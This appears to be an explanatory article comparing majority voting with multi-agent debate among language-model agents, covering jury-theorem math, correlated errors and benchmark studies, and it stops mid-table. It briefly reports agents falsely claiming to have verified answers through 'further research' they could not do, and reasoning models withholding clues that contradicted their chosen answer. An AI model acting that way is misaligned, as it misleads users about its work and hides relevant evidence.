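# Shared transcripts or independent votes: getting true answers from groups of language-model agents

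## Two ways to get one answer from many agents

A language model that answers the same question several times will often give different answers. Developers have two main ways to use them. They can collect separate answers and take the most common one, or they can let the answering models read one another's work and revise their answers before counting them. Products already use the second method. xAI's documentation for its Grok 4.20 multi-agent model describes several agents that "discuss and collaborate" on a query before a leader agent writes the final answer. Both methods are meant to produce an answer that is more likely to be true than a single model's, but they do not always produce the same answer.

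### One question, five agents

An example of a multiple-choice question is which of Los Angeles, Reno, San Diego and Las Vegas lies farthest west. The answer is Reno, at about 119.8 degrees west, compared with 118.2 for Los Angeles. Many people guess Los Angeles because it is on the Pacific, and forget how far east the California coast runs as it goes south.

Suppose five agents get this question. An agent is one running instance of a language model that gives its own answer. Even if all five are copies of the same model, their answers can differ because a model picks its words partly at random. Round 0 is the set of answers they give before seeing each other's. Suppose that in round 0 two agents answer Los Angeles and mention the ocean, one answers Reno and gives the two longitudes, one answers San Diego, and one answers Las Vegas.

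An independent vote stops there and counts the answers. Researchers in this field use "majority vote" to mean taking the most frequent answer, even if it has less than half the votes. Los Angeles therefore wins with two votes out of five, and the group gets the answer wrong.

With exchange, each agent then receives a shared transcript of the other agents' answers, with or without their reasoning, and answers again in round 1. Suppose two agents find the longitudes convincing and switch to Reno. In round 2, every agent reads the round 1 answers, and the last two switch too.

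| | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Los Angeles | Reno | Reno |
| Agent 2 | Los Angeles | Los Angeles | Reno |
| Agent 3 | Reno | Reno | Reno |
| Agent 4 | San Diego | Reno | Reno |
| Agent 5 | Las Vegas | Las Vegas | Reno |
| Majority vote | Los Angeles | Reno | Reno |

The same round 0 could have led to the wrong answer. If agents 4 and 5 had found "Los Angeles is on the ocean and Reno is in the desert" more persuasive than a pair of numbers, agent 3 might have given way too, and all five would have voted for Los Angeles. Someone who saw only round 2 would then have more reason to trust the wrong answer than someone who saw the two votes out of five in round 0.

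Researchers call the procedure in which agents read each other's answers multi-agent debate, although no agent has to defend a side. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) define it as a procedure where agents answer, revise over T rounds, and then have a voting rule pick the final answer. An independent vote is the same procedure with T set to zero. Other debate designs differ from an independent vote in more than the number of rounds. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, finds that most systems reach their single answer by majority vote, by a judge, or by consensus, meaning that no agent objects any longer. Systems also differ in which agents see whose output. The plain version, where every agent reads every other agent's output and a majority vote decides, is the natural one to compare with an independent vote.

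### What a group can add

One reason to ask several agents is that their mistakes may cancel. If three agents give three different wrong answers, two agents with the right answer outvote them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, applied this idea to a single model. They sampled 40 step-by-step solutions to each problem and took the most frequent final answer, on the hypothesis that faulty solutions are less likely than sound ones to agree. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with one solution per problem and 74.4% with the vote. That model is long out of date, but more elaborate methods are still usually compared with this one. Voting this way requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or letters.

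Voting does not cancel mistakes that the agents share. Two of the five agents above made the same mistake about the coast, and a hundred more copies of the same model might well have made it too. How much extra agents improve a vote therefore depends on how strongly their errors are correlated.

The other reason is that an argument can carry information that a vote loses. In the independent vote, agent 3's longitudes count for as much as agent 5's guess. In the experiments in *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three agents built on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, each with its own assigned role, answered separately and then debated for two rounds. The agents split two to one in 686 of 1,754 debates, and the lone agent was right in 175 of those splits, or 25.5%. A majority vote gets all 175 wrong, but always siding with the minority would be worse, since the lone agent was wrong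 in the other three quarters. The hope is that agents who read each other's arguments can tell when the minority is right.

### Why the two reasons pull apart

Errors cancel only if agents make them independently, but agents have to read one another's arguments to use them, and after that their answers are no longer independent. If agent 1 says Reno because agent 3 said Reno, its vote adds little evidence to agent 3's, and none if it copied the answer without checking the longitudes.

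*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) measured how much independence agents lose when they debate. It ran groups of three identical agents on three open models of 8 to 10 billion parameters (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B). Because an agent may change its mind simply from being asked again, the study compared debate with a no-peer control, in which the same agents reconsidered the same questions for as many rounds without seeing anyone else's answer. It measured independence as an effective number of independent voters, which is three if the agents' errors are unrelated and one if the agents are always right or wrong together. On questions where the agents had disagreed in round 0, twelve rounds of debate left between 1.02 and 1.07 effective voters, while the no-peer control left between 1.70 and 2.10.

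So three debating agents ended up worth about one, and the opinion they converged on was only slightly better than the original vote in these experiments. After three rounds, debate beat the round 0 vote by 1.2 percentage points on Qwen and on Gemma, and by an inconclusive 0.5 on Llama. The share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 points higher than in the control. Groups that began split two to one and ended unanimous settled on the original majority's answer in 73 to 83% of cases. Debate therefore mostly produced the answer a vote would have given anyway, and made it look more certain. These results come from small models on one benchmark, and larger models may use each other's arguments better.

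The same tension is sharper in *POIROT* (2026), where agents had to work out which component of a multi-agent system had caused a failure. They voted once on their own and once after reading every agent's assessment of its own work. Across nine pairings of model and benchmark, the first vote was unanimous in 0 to 39% of cases and the second in 30 to 79%. In one pairing, which used OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, the share of individual votes that were exactly right rose from 20% to 36%, but the group's answer did not improve. Each agent had learned something from the others, but the votes had become too alike for counting them to add much. Herding is when agents go further and give weight to others' choices at the expense of their own judgement.

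### Where multi-agent debate came from

The procedure in its usual form goes back to a May 2023 preprint, *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. The figures below come from the conference version by Du, Li and colleagues (2024) at MIT and Google DeepMind. They took the idea from Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* and from the common habit of solving a problem in two ways and looking for the error when the results disagree.

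In this protocol, several copies of a model first answer a question separately. A program then pastes the other agents' full responses into each agent's prompt and asks the agent to use them as additional advice and give an updated answer. This can repeat for any number of rounds, and if the agents still disagree at the end, the program takes the majority answer. Most of the experiments used three agents running gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early ChatGPT model, for two rounds. The researchers counted the first answers as a round, so this means round 0 and one exchange.

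One of their worked examples shows an exchange that went well. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent reached the correct total of 595 gems. The other set up its equation wrongly, tried a few values and arrived at 225. After reading the correct solution, it fixed the number of rubies but still miscounted the emeralds, and answered 560. It reached 595 after another exchange, whereas a vote on the two original answers would have tied.

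Du and his co-authors tested six tasks, five of which have percentage scores: sums with six numbers, GSM8K, MMLU (a multiple-choice test across school and professional subjects), naming a legal chess move, and writing accurate biographies of computer scientists. They used six agents for the independent vote so that it took about as much computation as three agents each answering twice.

| Task | Single agent | Independent vote | Debate |
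|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| MMLU | 63.9 | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Legal chess moves | 29.3 | 36.0 | 45.2 |
| Biographies | 66.0 | – | 73.8 |

There is no voting result for the biographies because there is no obvious way to count votes over free text. Debate also did better on the sixth task, choosing a strong chess move.

Debate does best in every row. But most tasks used only about a hundred questions, with reported margins of error around four points, so its lead over voting on either GSM8K or MMLU alone could be chance. The evidence is stronger because debate also led by five and eight points on two further samples of GSM8K problems, and with GPT-4 agents it scored 56% on the harder MATH problems, against 45% for voting. Adding more votes did not close the gap on MMLU, where ten agents with one exchange scored 71% and a vote of fifty scored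 67%. However, Choi and colleagues later tested other models on seven benchmarks and found that voting alone accounts for most of the gain people had credited to debate.

In a comparison in the appendix, Du and colleagues let agents see only the others' final answers, without the reasoning. Debate then scored 77.5 on arithmetic, 81.6 on GSM8K and 63.0 on MMLU, which is slightly above the independent vote on the first two tasks and below it on the third. Any gain from debate in these experiments therefore seems to have come mostly from seeing the other agents' reasoning.

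In one of the paper's transcripts, one agent said that the computer scientist Tomás Lozano-Pérez was born in Spain and another said Cuba. After one exchange, both answered Cuba, which is correct, and both wrote that they had confirmed it by "further research", though the procedure gave them no way to do any. Agents claim to have confirmed wrong answers just as easily, and the paper includes several debates that converged on a wrong answer.

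In AI safety, "debate" has an older meaning that is easy to confuse with multi-agent debate. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum contest between two agents in front of a human judge. Both agents see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. If one agent recommends a holiday in Bali and the other points out that the passport will not arrive in time, the first must rebut the objection or lose. Switching to a third destination counts as conceding. The purpose is to train systems that people can supervise on questions too hard for them to judge unaided, and the method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. After training, the system can answer without a debate. Multi-agent debate usually involves no training and no judge. Every agent is supposed to change its mind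 when it reads something better, and the exchange happens each time someone asks a question. Evidence that one method works is therefore weak evidence about the other.

### The choice in practice

Six model answers per question can come from six agents voting independently, or from three agents that each answer twice, the second time after reading each other's answers. The second option is better if, on the kind of question being asked, reading turns more wrong group answers into right ones than right ones into wrong ones, and if that net gain is larger than the gain from three extra votes. An example of one agent correcting its answer doesn't show this, because the group's vote might have been right without the correction. Every debate starts with a round 0, which also provides an independent vote of the three agents. If the later vote overturns that result, whoever runs the debate has to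 decide which answer to believe.

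## What independent voting achieves and where it stops

How well an independent vote does depends on how often the agents are right on each question, and on whether their wrong answers agree.

### The jury theorem

The standard argument for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 essay on majority decisions. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five agents has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three agents are. Exactly three are right 34.6% of the time, exactly four 25.9%, and all five 7.8%, so the majority is right 68.3% of the time.

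The group is right eight percentage points more often than its members, although no agent has gained any information. A majority vote of 11 such agents would be right 75.3% of the time, one of 25 agents 84.6%, and one of 101 agents about 98%. By Condorcet's theorem, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows, provided that each agent is right more than half the time and that the agents err independently. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 31.7% of the time, and extra agents lower that figure further.

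With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with fewer than half the votes. Choi and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for this case. If there are K options and the right answer is more likely than its nearest rival by a margin Δ, the chance that the vote fails shrinks exponentially once there are more than K/Δ² agents. That guarantee is weak for the group sizes people use. With four options and a margin of 20 percentage points, it applies only above 100 agents, though smaller groups may still do well.

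Whether the wrong answers agree can matter more than how many there are. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives an example with 20 responses to one question, 8 right and 12 wrong, where a vote takes the most common answer among nine responses drawn at random. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong responses all agree, and 97.8% of the time if they are all different. Individual accuracy, the average share of agents that are right, is 40% in both cases. This is one reason voting suits arithmetic problems, where there are many ways to reach a wrong number, better than yes-or-no questions, where every wrong answer is the same.

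### The ceiling

Condorcet's condition has to hold on each question, and an average over many questions can hide the ones where it fails. Suppose that every question has two possible answers. On 60% of the questions, which we can call the easier ones, each agent has a 70% chance of being right. On the other 40%, the harder ones, it has a 30% chance. Individual accuracy is then 54%, and someone who knew only that number might expect a large enough group to be right almost every time. Vote accuracy, the share of questions on which the majority vote is right, behaves quite differently:

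| Agents | Easier questions | Harder questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 30.0% | 54.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 21.6% | 55.7% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 16.3% | 56.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 7.8% | 58.4% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 59.7% |

Adding agents raises accuracy on the easier questions and lowers it on the harder ones. A very large group gets all the easier questions right and all the harder ones wrong, so vote accuracy approaches 60% and never passes it.

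Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that as samples from a model accumulate, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer. The vote therefore settles on the model's most common answer, and its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which that answer is right. This limit can be lower than the accuracy of a single answer. For example, suppose a model answers questions with two possible answers, and is right 95% of the time on 40% of them and 45% of the time on the rest. A single answer is right 65% of the time, but a very large vote is right only 40% of the time.

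With real models, voting accuracy levels off quickly. Bay and Yearick analysed other researchers' records of up to 10,000 sampled answers per problem. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 77% of the time with one answer, and its vote levelled off at 87%. On MATH-500, which has harder competition problems, the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was right about 27% of the time with one answer. Its vote reached 45% by about 64 samples and hardly moved after that, although at least one of 256 samples was right on 88% of the problems. This 43-point difference is the oracle gap, the share of questions on which some agent had the right answer minus the share on which the group's final answer was right.

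The MATH-500 records also show how much voting helps when wrong answers vary. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came on problems that the model usually got wrong. On those problems, its wrong answers varied so much that the right answer was still the most common.

On hard enough questions, voting lowers accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared a vote of 64 samples with a single sample on hard science problems. For the small models it tested, the vote had lower expected accuracy on most of the problems. Using two low-compute checks, based on a few samples, to choose which problems to vote on did not prevent this. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that voting helped on easy questions, was neutral or harmful on hard ones, and improved accuracy overall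 because most of the questions were easy. Part of this pattern follows from the study's definition of a hard question as one that single samples usually get wrong. Even so, the pattern means that a benchmark average is a poor guide to how voting will perform on a harder set of questions.

### Why copies of one model fail together

Samples from one model make correlated errors across a set of questions, and researchers often use this to explain the ceiling. On a single question with fixed settings, however, the samples are independent. Bay and Yearick compared five sessions of sampling on the same problems and found a correlation of under 0.001 after allowing for each problem's difficulty. Voting is still limited because every sample comes from the same distribution of answers. If that distribution favors a wrong answer, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to settle on it.

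A formula from survey statistics measures how much the samples overlap. If ρ is the correlation between two agents' being right across a set of questions, n agents carry as much information about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. In the example with easier and harder questions, ρ is about 0.15, so no number of agents is worth more than about six and a half. In the GSM8K and MATH records, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61, which puts the limit at about two. Strictly, the formula describes how precisely the samples estimate a model's accuracy on a benchmark. It does not give the accuracy of a vote, which also depends on which answer is most common and how the wrong ones are spread.

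*Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a majority vote of three runs of a Gemini model scored 77.4% on questions about what a video implies but doesn't show, against 78.5% for a single ordinary call. The one-point difference may be noise, but there is no sign of the gain that the jury theorem would suggest. When the model was wrong, two or more runs often shared the same misreading, such as counting one person twice because they appeared in two shots.

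Making the model's word choices more random doesn't help much either. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) raised the temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0.7 to 1.0 on five open models. The most common answer changed in only 2.9% of model-question pairs.

### Different models, similar mistakes

One remedy is to poll different models, but different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong option. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

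Even unrelated test-takers would choose the same wrong answers more often than random picking predicts, because test writers include wrong options that people find tempting. Differences between pairs of models are therefore more informative than a comparison with random picking. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. If a developer assembles a panel from the best available models, their mistakes will therefore probably overlap more than average.

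Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula above, three forecasters with errors this correlated are worth about 1.2 independent ones. The study cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research. Some questions also have surprising outcomes, which would make the errors of any group correlate.

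Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether consensus leads to truth. They put yes-or-no questions to five open models with between 4 and 235 billion parameters and sampled 25 answers per question from each. Averaged across the five models, voting among a model's 25 answers raised accuracy from 72.0% to 73.6% on BoolQ, a set of factual questions, but lowered it from 19.7% to 18.9% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard expert-level test. Pooling all 125 answers to each question did not reliably help either, and on questions about events after the models' training, every method did about as well as chance.

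These results are weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The paper used only 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 100 from each of the other sets. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam also rejected questions that leading models could answer, which helps to explain scores far below the 50% expected from random guessing. And the prompts asked for a bare yes or no, whereas voting has worked best when the samples reach their answers through different reasoning.

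Aggregation seems to succeed in mathematics because errors are scattered across many different answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues instead credit programs that can verify answers and filter out the wrong ones, but voting raised PaLM-540B's score on GSM8K without any such check. Their own figures are also consistent with scattered errors. On AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers, the most popular wrong answer accounted for 20 to 63% of the wrong responses on problems where the vote failed, compared with 100% on any yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer.

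A plain vote also weakens a mixed panel by counting its worst member as much as its best. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The study attributes this gap to shared misconceptions, and models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But giving weaker models equal votes would pull the result down even if their errors were unrelated. Weighting votes by past accuracy can address this, if someone has measured that accuracy.

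The same study reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and concludes that the group collectively "knows" the answer. This overstates the result, because on questions with four options, 15 agents guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. An oracle gap on multiple-choice questions can therefore consist mostly of lucky guesses, which no voting rule or discussion could be expected to pick out.

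There is also good evidence for mixing models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) took 12 candidate answers per question from one strong model, Qwen3-235B, and used agreement among different models to choose between them. This beat a vote among the 12 candidates on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 points. In the best case, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 56.7%. The study attributes the gain to errors being less correlated across models than within one. The other models' work came on top of the 12 candidates, so some of the gain may be due to extra computation. Still, with 60% agreement on errors, a panel can make use of the 40% where models disagree.

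### Vote against debate on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues make the most direct comparison of voting with debate. They ran five copies of a model and scored the majority vote before any exchange and again after debate. They tested three debate arrangements for two, three and five rounds each, making nine variants: every agent reads every other, each agent reads only some of the others, or one central agent combines the answers. The table gives percentages for the variant with the best average for each model. Both of these variants ran for two rounds, with each agent reading every other for Qwen2.5-7B and only some of the others for Llama-3.1-8B.

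| Benchmark (questions) | Qwen vote | Qwen debate | Llama vote | Llama debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (100) | 99.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K (300) | 94.0 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 81.3 |
| Professional medicine (272) | 79.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 80.1 |
| Formal logic (126) | 54.0 | 55.6 | 51.6 | 46.8 |
| HellaSwag (300) | 80.3 | 80.3 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
| CommonsenseQA (300) | 83.0 | 85.7 | 78.0 | 75.7 |
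| HH-RLHF (300) | 48.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 52.7 |
| Average | 76.9 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 69.9 |

HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, and HH-RLHF tests whether it can pick which of two responses people judged more helpful and harmless. A single Qwen agent averaged 72.1% and a single Llama agent 62.0%, so both methods beat a single agent, voting by the larger margin. Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical model in which exchange between agents does not change an agent's expected belief in the right answer.

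With Qwen, voting's higher average comes from arithmetic and GSM8K, where wrong answers are likely to differ from one another. On the other five benchmarks taken together, debate was slightly ahead, by 70.3% to 69.1%. With Llama, voting also led on those five, by 66.1% to 64.6%. If we pick the best of the nine debate variants separately for each benchmark, debate beats voting on five of the seven with Qwen and two of the seven with Llama. This comparison favors debate, since the highest of nine noisy scores is likely to be a lucky one.

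Most of debate's wins are also small. It leads by 8 questions out of 300 on CommonsenseQA and by 2 out of 126 on formal logic. A lead on HH-RLHF means little, because each question has only two options and every method scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. On arithmetic, discussion made the results worse, and by a much larger margin. Debating Qwen agents scored 76.0%, while a single agent working alone scored 81.4%.

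Choi and colleagues ran three smaller checks beyond this setup. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate variant 94.0%, and both scored 86.7% on HellaSwag. This is weak evidence that the finding extends to larger models, because it covers only two benchmarks and a single 32B agent scored 75.7% on GSM8K, well below the 7B model's 87.1%. A larger model from the same family should not be worse at grade-school arithmetic, so something about the setup probably lowered its score, perhaps answers being cut off at the 512-token limit.

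With three GPT-4 agents, voting and debate scored within about two points of each other on four benchmarks, and debate led only on CommonsenseQA, 87.9% to 87.2%. Debate did somewhat better when five Qwen2.5-7B agents were assigned different roles, such as doctor or programmer. It scored 84.2% on professional medicine, against 82.4% for voting, but voting still led on GSM8K, 93.7% to 89.0%.

The method used to extract the agents' final answers can change whether voting or debate scores higher. On GSM8K, Choi and colleagues measured 67.0% for voting and 75.3% for debate using the extraction method from the original 2023 debate paper. When they told the agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate scored 88.7%. The older method had missed many correct answers, and apparently missed fewer after a debate. Some of the gains that earlier papers credited to debate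 may therefore have come from answers that were easier to extract.

### Earlier warnings and a wider test

Doubts about debate go back at least to 2024, when *Should We Be Going MAD?* (Smit and colleagues) found that multi-agent debate (MAD) did not reliably beat other ways of combining several answers, and that its results depended heavily on settings. The experiments used mainly medical questions, so it was unclear whether the finding held for other subjects.

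Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*. They tested five published debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1), adjusting each method to make about six model calls per question. Each debate method did significantly better than a single step-by-step answer in at most 14% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The original debate method won 13.9% of its comparisons, tied 44.4% and lost 41.7%.

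Debate did even worse against voting. With GPT-4o-mini, a vote over step-by-step answers had the highest score on five of the seven benchmarks where voting was possible. The best debate method scored higher on the other two, with 75.9% to the vote's 74.0% on MATH and 68.9% to 67.1% on AGIEval, a collection of human admission and qualification exams. The researchers did not apply voting to the two programming benchmarks, because two correct programs can look different.

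Some of debate's deficit here may come from the prompts. On MMLU, telling GPT-4o-mini to think step by step raised the accuracy of a single answer from 65.3% to 80.7%. The original debate method scored 74.7%, and the vote scored 82.1%. Zhang and colleagues ran each debate method with its original code, so the debating agents did not necessarily start from answers as good as the ones in the vote. The results show that these published systems are a poor choice, but they are weaker evidence on whether reading other agents' arguments helps. Testing that requires comparing the same agents' vote before and after the exchange, as Choi and colleagues did.

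The same figures explain why earlier papers were more optimistic. With GPT-4o-mini, the debate methods beat a single agent given a bare prompt in 34 of 45 comparisons. Most of that advantage disappeared against a better-prompted agent. Both studies used models released in 2024 or earlier, so their results may not hold for current frontier models.

### Matching the budget

Five agents that answer once and then revise twice produce 15 answers, so their debate should be compared with a vote among 15 independent answers. If it beats a vote among only five, the reason may be that the agents did three times as much work. Choi and colleagues found that voting usually did no worse than debate, but they used a vote among only five, so their comparison, if anything, favored debate.

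Counting answers still understates what debate costs, because the agents also have to read. Suppose each answer is 500 tokens long, where a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Either method writes 15 answers, or 7,500 tokens. But in each of the two rounds of exchange, each of the five debating agents also reads five answers, including its own last one, which adds 25,000 tokens of reading. Reading a token usually costs less than writing one. Debate is also slower, because each round must wait for the previous one to finish, while 15 independent answers can all run at once.

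A fair test also gives both methods the same models, prompts and way of extracting answers. A control in which agents answer a second time without seeing their peers' responses can then separate the effect of reading those responses from the effect of a second attempt.

Voting accuracy levels off as votes are added, so researchers should report that limit as well as the result of a vote that uses as much computation as the debate. In the earlier example with easier and harder questions, five votes score 56.7% and 15 votes score 59.0%. A debate among five agents that scored 58% after two exchanges would beat the five votes it started from but lose to 15 votes, which use the same amount of computation. A debate that scored 62% would do better than any number of votes could. Du and his co-authors came close to reporting the limit with their vote of fifty on MMLU, although debate's lead over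 that vote could easily be chance.

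## When exchange can find answers that voting misses

An independent vote selects the answer that the agents most often reach alone. Exchange can do better only if reading the shared transcript gives the agents something that more votes would not. The clearest example is evidence that only one agent has.

### Evidence that no agent holds alone

Suppose three agents must choose between two job candidates, Ann and Ben, and the better candidate is the one with more strengths. Ann has two, and all three agents know both. Ben has three, but each agent knows only one, a different one in each case. Every agent counts two strengths for Ann and one for Ben, so all three vote for Ann. Thirty more agents with the same partial information would vote the same way. If each agent shares the strength it knows about Ben before voting, they can all see that he has three strengths to Ann's two.

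Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the task in 1985 to study how groups of people pool information. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, in which groups talked much more about facts everyone knew than about facts only one member knew. These groups were also less likely to find the right option than groups whose members all had the full information.

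Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned the task into a benchmark for language models called HiddenBench. In one of its tasks, four agents choose between three destinations. All four know that West City, over a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy and that a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. Each agent then has one clue of its own:

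- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

Each clue is of little use alone, but the first two together rule out the bridge, and the last two together rule out the tunnel. That leaves the driveway to North Hill.

HiddenBench has 65 such tasks. The researchers wrote three, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents got it right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when each had only its own share. Nobody tells the agents that the others know different things.

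Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, individual accuracy after discussion averaged 30.1%, while a single agent with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Before discussion, accuracy ranged from 8% to 22% depending on the model, so discussion usually helped, but by very different amounts. Gemini-2.5-Pro rose from about 22% to 67%, while GPT-5-Nano did not improve.

The baseline here is the agents' own first answers, not an independent vote that uses the same amount of compute. That matters less than usual because the researchers selected tasks that agents with partial information mostly get wrong, so a bigger vote would mostly repeat the same mistake. A single agent with all the information in its prompt is a stronger baseline.

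To find out what goes wrong in the discussions, Li, Naito and Shirado changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| Discussion, with an extra agent summarizing each round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Two rounds of stating facts and doubts, then a vote | 80.0 | 72.7 |
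| First message includes everything the agent knows | 92.6 | 98.2 |

The agents had little trouble combining the clues once the transcript contained every clue, but in free discussion they agreed on an option before anyone had mentioned the clues against it. Telling them to share everything helped only partly, and GPT-4.1 reached 47% on three tasks. The procedure in the third row worked better. In each of its two rounds, every agent had to state one or two relevant facts and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong.

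Newer models have the same difficulty. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on split-evidence tasks in August and September 2026. Discussion did much better than a majority vote over first answers on HiddenBench, but only slightly better on multi-step questions and medical diagnoses, and the votes used less compute. The study links smaller gains to agents hiding their disagreement more often. On the study's own hidden-profile tasks, models that reason before answering tended to share clues that supported their own choice and withhold the others. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, shared the decisive clues more often and so gained more from discussion.

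If all the evidence fits into one prompt, a developer should put it there rather than rely on a discussion to combine it. Exchange is useful when that is impossible, for example because the documents are too long, agents have access to different systems, or each agent collects its own evidence as it works.

### Splitting the evidence on purpose

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, argue for dividing evidence among agents even when they could all read everything, because agents that read different documents should make less similar mistakes. In their simplified model, a share s of each agent's error comes from documents that everyone reads and the rest from documents that only that agent reads. If both parts vary equally, the correlation between two agents' errors is

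s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

This value is 1 when the agents share everything and 0.5 when they share half. The model assumes that private documents lead to unrelated errors, which is optimistic for documents about the same event.

The researchers tested the idea on 375 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, with up to 30 documents for each question. Three agents running gpt-5.4-mini all read the most relevant half of the documents and divided the other half among them. Each agent gave a probability, read the others' probabilities and reasons, and then gave a new probability. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

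Over three runs, exchange improved the average score from 0.208 to 0.189 (lower is better). With DeepSeek-V3.2, the score improved from 0.184 to 0.163. The agents had to see one another's reasons for this to work. In a single run where they exchanged only probabilities, they scored 0.211, slightly worse than the 0.206 with no exchange.

It is less clear that splitting the evidence helped. Groups with split evidence averaged 0.189 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.009, while agents that all read everything scored 0.193 after exchange, so the difference could be chance. The paper's headline score of 0.178 comes from a single run with split evidence. Groups that exchanged reasons also used more computation, making six forecasts per question instead of three.

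### Answers that are easier to check than to find

When all the agents have read the same material, another agent's message cannot add evidence. Li, Tao and colleagues make this point using the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory under which processing a source can never increase the information it carries about the truth. Debate can still help, because language models do not draw every conclusion that their evidence supports. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some work, but an agent that has called the number prime can see its mistake by multiplying 89 by 97. If only one agent in five finds the factors, it will be outvoted, but in an exchange it may convince the others by showing them the factors.

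*Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of four Qwen2.5-3B agents on mathematics problems from MATH-500. When exactly one agent started with the right answer, accuracy after debate was 64%. In a vote on the starting answers, that one right answer could at best have tied.

But agents also abandon right answers. Suppose a vote gets 90% of questions right, and on another 5% one agent has the right answer but is outvoted. An exchange that corrects half of that 5% gains 2.5 percentage points. If it also gets wrong one in twenty of the questions the vote got right, it loses 4.5 points. Exchange is more likely to help on harder questions, where the right answer, if any agent has it, is more likely to be held by a minority.

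Yang and colleagues tested this with an equal budget of up to 16 answers per problem. They took the difficult problems from AIME, which is much harder than MATH-500. The table uses percentages to compare a vote among 16 answers with eight agents that each answered twice.

| Model | MATH-500, vote | MATH-500, debate | AIME, vote | AIME, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 59.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
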